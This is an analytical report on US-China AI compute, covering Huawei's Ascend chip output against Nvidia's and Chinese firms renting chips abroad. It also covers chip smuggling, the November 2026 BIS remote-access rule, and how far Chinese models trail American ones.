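The best-known comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), estimated that Huawei would produce computing power equal to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Those figures come from its aggressive case, which assumes Huawei's output is twice that in the median case.

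| Assumption | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The think tank multiplies the number of chips by the TPP of each. For 2025, Huawei's 800,000 910C chips, with a TPP of about 12,000 each, total about 9.6 billion. The think tank cites reports that 80 per cent of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells, which have a TPP of between 36,000 and 60,000, and the rest were older chips like the H200. Nvidia's total is therefore between 144 and 230 billion, and Huawei's is between 4 and 7 per cent of that. The percentage falls in later years because the think tank projects that Huawei will move from the 910C to the weaker 950 while Nvidia's chips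 improve every year.

The aggressive case of 800,000 chips turned out to be close for 2025. The think tank had described that figure as double the highest public estimates, but IDC and SemiAnalysis both put shipments at about 800,000.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 can be converted into H200-equivalents by comparing the chips' total processing performance (TPP). The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's roughly 15,800.

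| Chip | Number | TPP of each | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 8,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 12,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **about 870,000** |

Epoch AI's total is 880,000. If every Ascend chip fell as far below its specifications as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the total would be about 690,000. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for export to China in six months were all H200s, they would provide at least as much compute as the higher total.

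Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's share is just under 4 per cent, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations expected about the same ratio but more chips from both companies. Both estimates use total processing performance (TPP), which is based on 4-bit arithmetic for Nvidia's B300. At 8 bits, the B300 has about five times the performance of Huawei's 950 instead of about seven, so Huawei's share would be somewhat higher.

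Counting designers other than Huawei and Nvidia changes the comparison between China and the United States little. Huawei's Chinese rivals shipped about 840,000 chips in 2025. If these were on average as good as Cambricon's best, they would add about a third to Huawei's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Google's chips also add about a third to Nvidia's.

The 2 per cent forecast for 2027 may be too low. It assumes that Huawei will sell only 950s that year, because the Ascend 960, with twice the performance, was not due until the fourth quarter. Huawei has since brought the training version forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). If half of the 4 million chips were 960s, the share would be about 3 per cent.

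Solving the memory shortage would help far more, but not enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would provide only about a sixth of the compute Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

### Linking 384 chips together

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks with fast connections, so that they can work on one model much as the chips in a single server do. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in one rack. The totals in the table are each chip's specifications multiplied by the number of chips. The power figure for Huawei's system assumes that it is as efficient as Huawei's Horinger data centre, which uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

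| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack with 72 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4.6 million | 3.9–4.3 million |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 21 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second |
| HBM stacks | about 3,070 | 576 |
| Power | about 610 kilowatts | roughly 140 kilowatts |

The Huawei system slightly exceeds Nvidia's rack in TPP and has twice the memory bandwidth, but it uses more than four times the power. China can supply the power, but the number of chips is a more serious problem, because the system's 384 chips use over five times as many HBM stacks as the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack. If CXMT and its Chinese rivals made 2 million stacks a year, that would be enough for about 650 Huawei systems.

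Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 910Cs, well over half the number SemiAnalysis estimated for all of 2025. The links between chips also use a lot of power. In its next system, built around the Ascend 960, Huawei plans to replace 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 that are more capable, which it says will save more than 550 kilowatts.

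### Have export controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese cloud companies that used to prefer Nvidia now order Huawei's Ascend chips in bulk. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in looser controls, but the shipment figures support its claim.

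However, Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since long before the controls. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and a second with about 204 billion in 2019. CXMT was founded in 2016. SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip by July 2022, when TechInsights identified one in a bitcoin-mining machine, three months before the first controls on AI chips. A third fund, of 344 billion yuan, followed in 2024 and put about $2 billion into CXMT. Each fund was larger than the one before it, and nobody knows how large the third would have been without the controls.

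Huawei's best-known success, the Mate 60 Pro, also followed restrictions that predate the 2022 rules on AI chips. Huawei released the phone in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. Brookings presents it as Huawei's response to losing access to American technology, which began in 2019. The phone is good evidence that a company under sanctions will invest in substitutes, but weak evidence of how the 2022 rules affected AI chips.

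ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip bans, argues that controls on chips hasten China's rise, while controls on chipmaking equipment slow it. This is plausible, because chip controls give Chinese designers customers and equipment controls limit what they can make. Shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips can't confirm it, because much of their growth up to 2025 came from TSMC processors and Samsung memory. That growth reflects Huawei's success in getting round the controls as much as improvements in Chinese factories.

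Other causes are just as hard to separate from the effects of US export controls. ChatGPT came out a month after the October 2022 rules and raised demand for AI chips everywhere. Beijing's import limits then kept customers with Huawei even when Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200. Chinese officials might have protected Huawei even without the controls, or the controls might have convinced them that they had to.

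In 2025 and 2026, the controls on memory and equipment almost certainly reduced Chinese output by more than the extra demand increased it, because Huawei already had more orders than it could fill. The money and experience those orders bring will take longer to raise output. Epoch AI expects domestic HBM production to grow enough by 2028 that the performance of each chip will begin to replace memory supply as Huawei's main constraint.

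## How much restricted compute do Chinese companies reach through foreign data centres and smuggling?

Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents of compute in other countries. Smugglers had probably brought about another 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. The two differ legally, though news reports often conflate them. Shipping a restricted chip to China without a licence is a crime. Companies and their lawyers generally treated renting the same chip in Malaysia as legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

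### Which Chinese companies rent, and how much?

Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. American and Chinese technology companies are spending billions of dollars on data centres in Malaysia, where *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes the strain on local resources. The New York Times examined 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and found that companies with some Chinese owners or customers had built at least 29 of them (Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). American banks, hedge funds and pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in such companies by the end of September. The count of 29 doesn't show how much of each site Chinese customers use.

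Rental contracts are private, so the chip counts come from press reports. The table lists four deals that the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times have reported since late 2025. A GB200 or GB300 combines Blackwell chips with an Nvidia general-purpose processor.

| Chinese customer | Location | Operator | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | about 36,000 B200s |
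| Tencent | Osaka, Japan | Datasection | most of about 15,000 Blackwells |
| Tencent | Indonesia | Nscale | 6,000 GB300s |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company | Indonesia | Indosat | about 2,300 GB200s |

Nscale, a British cloud company, has about $3 billion in compute leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

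In 8-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, so the four deals together come to at most about 140,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of the million reported by the South China Morning Post. Either most rental deals have gone unreported or the million is too high. A million is at least physically plausible. That many H100s and their servers would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the roughly 15 gigawatts of total data-centre capacity that *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates for Asia outside China.

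Rented chips probably make up between a quarter and two fifths of the compute that Chinese companies can use. The higher figure is based on a total of the million H100-equivalents they rent, the million or so they owned at the end of 2025, and the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. The lower figure adds to that total the chips that Huawei and its Chinese rivals were likely to make in 2026, about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips make up a larger share of the compute for training large models, because they are mostly Blackwells in well-connected clusters.

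### Why companies thought renting was legal

US export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, such as goods, software and technical information. A customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Malaysia receives only the results of a calculation. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity in this way and reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it, according to the investor Stephen Wu in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

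Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use abroad. BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). So ByteDance could not buy Blackwells for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance. Under the guidance, genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had until BIS gave further notice.

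In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. This suggests that existing rules do not cover ordinary rentals, since the bill would otherwise have little purpose.

Pressure on the administration grew over the summer. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began to map how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips. By early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for capacity from European cloud companies, according to Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026). The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms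 rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that other Chinese developers were hurrying to reserve chips abroad because they expected new restrictions.

*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had started to set its own limits, telling cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. If Nvidia measures this share by number of chips, an operator with 15,000 B300s could still rent more than 7,000 of them to Chinese companies. The rule that BIS issued a week later allows about 200 without a licence.

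### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule?

The rule controls the supply of chips to a data centre, not the rental of them. The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, such as Nvidia, a server maker or a data-centre company, therefore needs the licence, rather than the Chinese customer. This also lets BIS use its established power over goods without waiting for Congress to extend it to services.

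A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if all four of these conditions hold. The first three follow Morrison Foerster's account, and the fourth is an exemption in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026):

1. The shipment contains advanced AI chips, such as H200s or Blackwells, or servers built around them.
2. The supplier knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
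3. That compute exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
4. The compute is not for a commercial recommender system, which is software that chooses videos for social-media users or products for online shoppers.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The headquarters test applies to a company's ultimate parent, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

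The table shows how many chips it takes to reach the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips that reach 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 200–220 | 25–28 |

Three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks total 11.7 to 13.0 million, which reaches or nearly reaches the limit. All the deals in the earlier table far exceed it. INF Tech's is about 7 times the limit, Tencent's Indonesian deal 27 to 30 times, and ByteDance's more than 100 times.

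The threshold is in practice stricter for newer chips, because the B300's TPP reflects its 4-bit speed, while companies mostly train at 8 or 16 bits. At 8 bits, a cluster of B300s at the threshold can do about two thirds as much arithmetic per second as 760 H200s.

Even 760 H200s are not many for training. At top speed they would take about 97 days to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or about eight months at a more realistic 40 per cent of top speed. A Chinese company staying below the threshold could therefore train a medium-sized model or fine-tune an existing one, but it could not train a competitive frontier model in a useful time.

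BIS treats data centres as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition restricts training much more than inference, because training needs fast connections between all the chips working on a model. Ten unconnected data centres could each run copies of a finished model for a Chinese company, each with its own allowance of 12,000,000 TPP.

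The control also applies after delivery. An operator that first rents its chips to a Japanese bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer needs a licence once the Chinese use exceeds the threshold, even if the operator played no part in the original export. Controlled American chips remain subject to the rule when they are inside a foreign-made server.

### Five countries and a 90-day deadline

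Under a second requirement, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add others. The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited more than a hundred countries.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter files reports on the shipments. Microsoft could put Blackwells in a Malaysian data centre without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so an American operator that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to ByteDance faces the same test as any other operator.

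Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". The threat is effective against an operator that wants to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips. It matters less to one that has all the chips it needs, because BIS can't easily take back hardware already running in another country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the deadline as covering pending and ongoing chip sales. Morrison Foerster's narrower account is probably more reliable because it cites the relevant paragraph of the rule.

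BIS also used the rule to make claims about whether earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If those projects were legal, their operators only need a licence from now on, but if some were not, suppliers could face penalties for sales they made years ago.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions strongly support the industry's position on rentals, but do not settle whether every sale of chips to a cloud company was legal. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier could need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese users with military-intelligence or weapons purposes. Exporters also needed a licence if the real buyer was Chinese. Whether each earlier deal was legal therefore probably depends on who owned the chips and what the supplier knew. BIS would struggle to show that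 ordinary commercial rentals were illegal in general.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the estimates rely on very different evidence. The think tank CNAS estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, based on press reports and other scattered public information. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the roughly three months after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

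$1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or 37,000 H100-equivalents, at the roughly $490,000 that sellers then asked for an eight-chip B200 server. A full year at that rate would bring in about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025 implies much more smuggling. If CNAS's estimate for 2024 is right, up to 520,000 of those were smuggled before 2024 or during 2025. That is possible, because the Financial Times figure is a minimum based on deals its reporters could document, and newer chips add more compute per smuggled server. SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts, based on a mismatch in trade statistics, is higher still. All these estimates imply that smuggling is large relative to what China can buy legally, but they differ on its size.

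Reports about particular AI developers are weaker evidence. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of smuggled chips. DeepSeek did not comment, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence and called the account far-fetched. Bloomberg obtained documents that appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Exporters need a licence to send these chips there. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, the 32 servers would hold 256 B300s, enough for experiments but not for a frontier training run.

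### What have prosecutors shown?

Courts have established only a tiny part of the smuggling that analysts estimate. In the clearest case, the owner of a Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said the defendants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $27,000 each, that would be about 6,000 chips, or 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

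The largest smuggling allegations have not been proven in court. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other people, but not the company itself. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of a scheme to supply China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. If a typical server with eight chips cost $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. This one alleged scheme could account for a tenth or more of Epoch AI's median estimate, which makes estimates in the hundreds of thousands of chips more plausible.

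Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they made false statements about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Suppliers had sent the servers to Singapore, and from there they went on to Malaysia. Singapore brought the case under its own fraud law because it does not directly enforce other countries' export controls.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Under BIS's earlier interpretation of the law, that business could be legal. There is also an allegation that some of the chips went to China, a separate issue that the debate tends to confuse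 with selling capacity abroad.

Johnson cites reports that a former senior executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If an eight-chip Blackwell server cost $500,000, $12 billion would buy 192,000 chips, or about 450,000 H100-equivalents. This total may include chips that Megaspeed installed where it said it did, so it is not an estimate of smuggling.

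The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and published details on 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang. American officials inspected the company in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same year. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, and investigations continue.

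Criminal charges followed in December. US prosecutors allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese chief executive, worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia servers to China. Their indictment includes a photograph of Shao with Liaw at an American manufacturer's office in California in early January 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The photograph connects the two men but does not show where any server went. The prosecutors still have to prove diversion in court. Singapore's police found no offence, but they apply Singaporean law, so their finding doesn't rule out diversion.

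### Can BIS enforce the rules?

BIS is a small agency for this job. Congress gave it $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, which is less than Nvidia's revenue now comes to in five hours. CNAS has reported that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications from American companies were stuck at the agency, and the new country requirement will add more from five fast-growing markets. In the Megaspeed case, the first public charges came two years after the investigation began.

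Enforcement also depends on departments that disagree. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of blocking his and other departments, which had spent months calling for a tougher line on Megaspeed and on chip sales abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The press release alone doesn't prove that Commerce resisted, but Bessent's account is consistent with McGuire's claim. BIS, which is part of Commerce, now has to interpret the rule and decide on licences under it.

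Much of the checking will fall to cloud companies. An operator can see who signed the contract, who pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It often can't see the customer's data or software, especially if the customer rents whole servers and encrypts its work. Hundreds of connected chips running at full capacity for weeks are a strong sign of training, but don't show who will own the model. A Chinese company with a subsidiary abroad is fairly easy to identify, but a company with Chinese investors and its headquarters in Singapore is harder, because the test is based on headquarters while the ownership checks go further.

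The exemption for recommender systems is probably the weakest point in the rule. ByteDance has a commercial need for thousands of chips to recommend videos, and the same chips can train a language model. A data-centre operator that respects its customer's privacy has little way to tell which use ByteDance is making of the chips. BIS would have to rely on contracts and on any monitoring it requires as a condition of supply.

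The rule also has a gap in places where suppliers need no licence for an ordinary customer, including those involved in Tencent's Osaka deal and Moonshot's search in Europe. BIS may never see an application there unless the supplier recognises that the user is Chinese. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tougher export controls. Japan or Germany would probably take this threat seriously, but carrying it out against an ally would also hurt the United States. Cooperation has worked better so far. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips, which targets smuggling but doesn't affect rentals. Location verification, a technical check of where a chip is, would also help against smuggling but can't show who is logging in.

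Industry has practical as well as legal objections to the rule. BIS issued it without first asking for comments, and it took effect three days after its release. Morrison Foerster suggests the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment, since an operator with several connected data centres may have to separate its Chinese customers from the rest. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. Jensen Huang had argued more broadly for loose controls, saying that American companies competing abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals. His argument has some force for inference, where Huawei's chips are already usable. For training, Chinese companies have paid to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, so they evidently still find those chips hard to replace.

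## How far does limited compute hold back Chinese AI developers?

On most measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 performed about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier, much the same lag as in 2025. Chinese developers blame scarce chips for slow research, late models and limits on new customers, and calculations of the compute required for large training runs support this claim. But they have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the American compute, so scarce chips can't fully explain the gap.

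### What developers use compute for

A developer needs compute to run experiments, to train the final model and to serve users.

Most experiments are small training runs that test a new design or a new mix of data before the developer commits to an expensive final run. Together they can take more compute than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models probably took less than half of it. With fewer chips, a team tests fewer ideas, or tests them at a small scale where the results may not carry over to a large model. Outsiders can't see this effect because developers don't announce which ideas they left untested.

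The final training run occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. A developer without enough chips can train a smaller model, use less text or accept a longer run. But a model that takes a year to train has a year-old design when it comes out.

A shortage of compute for serving users immediately leads to slow answers, usage caps, higher prices or closed sign-ups. The developer loses revenue, as well as data on what users ask for that would help it improve its next model.

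Training, research and serving users all require the same chips, so a popular model can slow down work on its successor. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. In February 2025 it disclosed that serving V3 and its sister model R1 occupied about 1,800 H800s on average over a day, nearly as many as it had used to train V3. At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved chips from serving to research and training.

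Training and inference have also become less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts takes much the same computation as answering users, so chips suited only to inference can do part of the training.

### How long would a frontier training run take?

At 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed, an H200 performs about 396 trillion operations per second. For a run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 of them:

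10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 25 million seconds, or 293 days

With 100,000 H200s, the same run takes about 29 days.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's data on models up to December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but marks the figure as speculative. The table shows the same calculation for several models.

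| Training run | Estimated operations | On 10,000 H200s | On 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 days | 1 day |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 44 days | 4 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 193 days | 19 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 146 days |

Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. That is more than enough to train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, but a training run as large as Grok 4's would take impractically long. Training with 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve training time, but American developers can use it too, and their largest runs in 2026 were probably bigger than Grok 4's.

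Chinese developers can ease their compute shortage by renting chips in data centres abroad. ByteDance rents roughly 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, which have the processing performance of about 82,000 H200s, enough to complete a training run of Grok 4's size in six months. The new US licence requirement for such data centres therefore affects the largest Chinese training runs most.

### The gap in late 2026

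Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, up to the end of 2025. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145, against 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The top score had been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a nine-point gap amounts to nearly eight months of progress.

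The top score has since risen faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November, 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score a year earlier. Epoch AI revised its scoring method during that year, but this changed the stronger models' scores by only about a point on average. At the faster pace, a seven-month lag equals about 12 points instead of eight, so the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

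Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four months on average. This is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, since Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests. It treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance of success is:

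p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability into points, with 400 points equal to ten times better odds of solving a task. It gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) gave about 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

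The gap was much smaller on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, where V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. The two estimates differ largely because of tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. The two models scored almost the same in mathematics.

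The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the index. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* notes that K3 outscored GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out in April and Fable 5 in June, so American developers passed K3's level between those months, which puts K3 one to three months behind.

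That range shows a general difficulty with measuring gaps in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. An analyst has to compare it with the American model that scored just above or just below it, or fit trend lines to both countries' results. Each method gives a different answer from the same scores.

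| Source | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index | Chinese models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, overall index | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1–3 |

K3 is probably weaker than its ranking suggests. The Decoder reports that it came first in a test where people judge website design, but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions. Some American models solved nearly 90 per cent. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers also found K3 well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks.

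Analysts disagree about whether the gap has widened since 2025. CAISI's trend lines show it widening, but The Decoder points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI answers to an administration that wants American models to win, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't train for its private ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from six to nine months (a disputed estimate) to perhaps three to five.

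Percentages are a less useful measure of the gap between the US and China because all good models score close to 100 per cent on easy tests, where a small difference can represent many months of progress. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at a record low of around 3 per cent in October, and Stanford HAI had put it at 2.7 per cent in the spring.

The evidence doesn't show that Chinese models have clearly fallen more months behind American ones since 2025. K3 probably narrowed the gap in July, and American releases in the autumn probably reopened some of it. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That estimate covers only cybersecurity, where Chinese models have been weak.

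### What the developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, the company said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

At Alibaba, serving customers used up compute that researchers wanted. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI used huge amounts of compute for next-generation research, while his team was stretched thin and spent most of its compute on meeting delivery demands. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Alibaba could still train very large models. NDTV describes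 its Qwen3.8 Max Preview, from the summer of 2026, as having 2.4 trillion parameters.

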